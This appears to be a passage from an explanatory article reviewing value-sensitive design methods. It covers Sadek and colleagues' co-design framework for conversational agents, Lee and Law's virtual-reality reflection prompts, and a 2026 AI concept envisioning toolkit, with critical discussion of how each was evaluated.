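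The framework's first two activities also use blank cards instead of ready-made prompts like the Envisioning Cards, so a question such as what happens to years of stored conversations will probably come up only if a participant thinks of it. Sadek and colleagues prefer to draw values from the people concerned because ready-made values are abstract and may not suit every group or setting. This partly answers Le Dantec's objection to values that researchers choose in advance, but it gives up the general concerns that designer prompts were meant to add.

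The second activity adds a way to decide among revisions, which the model lacks. It uses value dams and flows, the method that removes options that even a few stakeholders strongly object to. Sadek and colleagues have the whole group discuss which requirements should pass, whereas other projects set a numerical threshold. This discussion could be an improvement for the mother in hiding in the school bus example, because she might persuade the others if she felt able to speak.

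Sadek and colleagues made these changes partly to help developers, who often can't use the results of co-design until someone translates them into technical terms. Many developers regard that translation as extra work. Both groups therefore draw their flowcharts with standard conversation patterns from an existing framework, and the record of the role-play serves as a first prototype.

### Did the chatbot framework work?

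As of 2023, Sadek and colleagues had planned a test of the framework but had not run it. A team and its stakeholders would use the framework to design an agent and write its script, while an independent designer would write a second script from the same brief without the framework. The agent's target users would then rate how well each script embodied the intended values and the users' own values. A flaw in this comparison is that the first script might score higher simply because stakeholders helped to write it.

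On a web page about her doctoral project, Sadek describes a better comparison, in which the alternative prototype also came from collaborative design but without the framework. Any difference would therefore be easier to attribute to the framework. Industry practitioners worked on a fictional case in the workshops. A fictional case makes a study easier to run, but it removes the deadlines and budgets that might lead a real team to drop an inconvenient requirement.

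The journal version, also called *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2025), reports that the framework made the people building agents more sensitive to values, empowered users, improved collaboration and led to prototypes that embodied values. These findings come from workshops, interviews and a comparative survey. The paper also offers 14 guidelines for other teams.

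These findings are encouraging for the framework, but they are less informative about the 2013 model. The framework combines the model's structure with role-play, value rankings and several other techniques, and testing them all together can't show which ones helped.

Sadek has continued to promote the toolkit. The lab she directs at CHIA, a center for AI research at the University of Cambridge, features it as a spotlight project. A website called *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values* presents it to teams that build chatbots.

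### Prompts in virtual reality

In *Value Reflection*, Lee and Law (2023) wanted instead to help people understand their own values. They name the action-reflection model as one of the inspirations for their project on designing virtual spaces. People would receive prompts while working together in virtual reality, for instance on a virtual town. Software would identify agreements and conflicts between the values represented by different buildings and their positions. The paper describes a plan for research in progress, with no finished system or results.

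The plan drops the distinction between stakeholder prompts and designer prompts. The town's designers are also its stakeholders, and software would find the conflicts for them to think about. The prompts would arrive while people were still building, which is closer to reflection-in-action than the 2013 sessions, where participants stopped to reconsider a design they had already made.

It is not obvious how the software would determine what a building means to someone. A wall around a neighborhood may represent safety to one designer and exclusion to another. If the software labeled it "safety", it could hide a disagreement that the designers needed to discuss. Lee and Law also suggest that prompts could point out differences between a designer's values and those of other stakeholders, which would restore some of the outside perspective. But the software would need reliable information about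 what those stakeholders value.

Lee and Law do have reasons to tie prompts to a specific situation. They cite an earlier study by Huldtgren, one of the action-reflection model's authors, in which people described stories and photos on a website and chose a related value from a list. Participants struggled to understand the listed values and connect them to their own experiences. Value scenarios avoid much of this difficulty.

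Lee and Law's own evidence that reflection has effects comes from a study of a climate change documentary. A researcher asked some participants about their views and values before and after they watched it. Two weeks later, those who had engaged with the questions reported significantly more changes in behavior, such as buying less meat. However, people who think hard about such questions may already have been readier to change, and these changes in behavior don't show that reflection improves a design.

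### Related uses of cards and prompts

Two of the model's authors used similar materials in other work. In "Music is My Life", Woelfer asked homeless young people questions related to the Envisioning Cards. In 2016, Yoo used prompts about the distant future in co-design work with members of the Rwandan diaspora. Both projects used techniques related to the model's, but using a card or a prompt does not by itself make a session an example of the model.

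The same distinction applies to a recent toolkit from the University of Washington. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, built on the Envisioning Cards to help professional designers think about AI products. Their toolkit has three parts:

- a library of eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate
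- 24 cards about values and potential harms
- a map on which designers place two of the cards along the axes and their product ideas in between

Designers using this toolkit put values in conflict with each other and with possible harms, rather than identifying values and stakeholders as they would with the Envisioning Cards. The toolkit has no prompts written by stakeholders.

Thirty designers rated the first version, which lacked the map, after watching videos of it. They gave it an average of 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Most were reluctant to leave their usual software for a separate website, and 21 questioned the sliders for scoring a design on each value. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed the sliders, added the map and moved everything to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers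 already use.

Twelve other designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes each. One was sketching an AI system that would detect stress in students and suggest breaks. After putting the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer began to see the feature as taking a choice away from students, and restructured the whole concept. Eleven of the twelve came up with specific features only after using the cards. But nobody worked on the same task without the toolkit, so some of these changes might have come with time alone.

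The timing of a prompt may affect how much designers revise. Designers who reached the cards about harm within the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who reached them later. But the early group also had more time left to revise, and designers who looked for harms sooner may have been more willing to change their minds. The averages are also puzzling, because whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people can't produce either figure.

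If the difference is real, it would favor introducing the first prompt soon after the first sketch, before people have spent long on the details. It wouldn't show that a team should hand out prompts before anyone has designed anything, because all 12 designers began by sketching ideas, as participants do in the action-reflection model.
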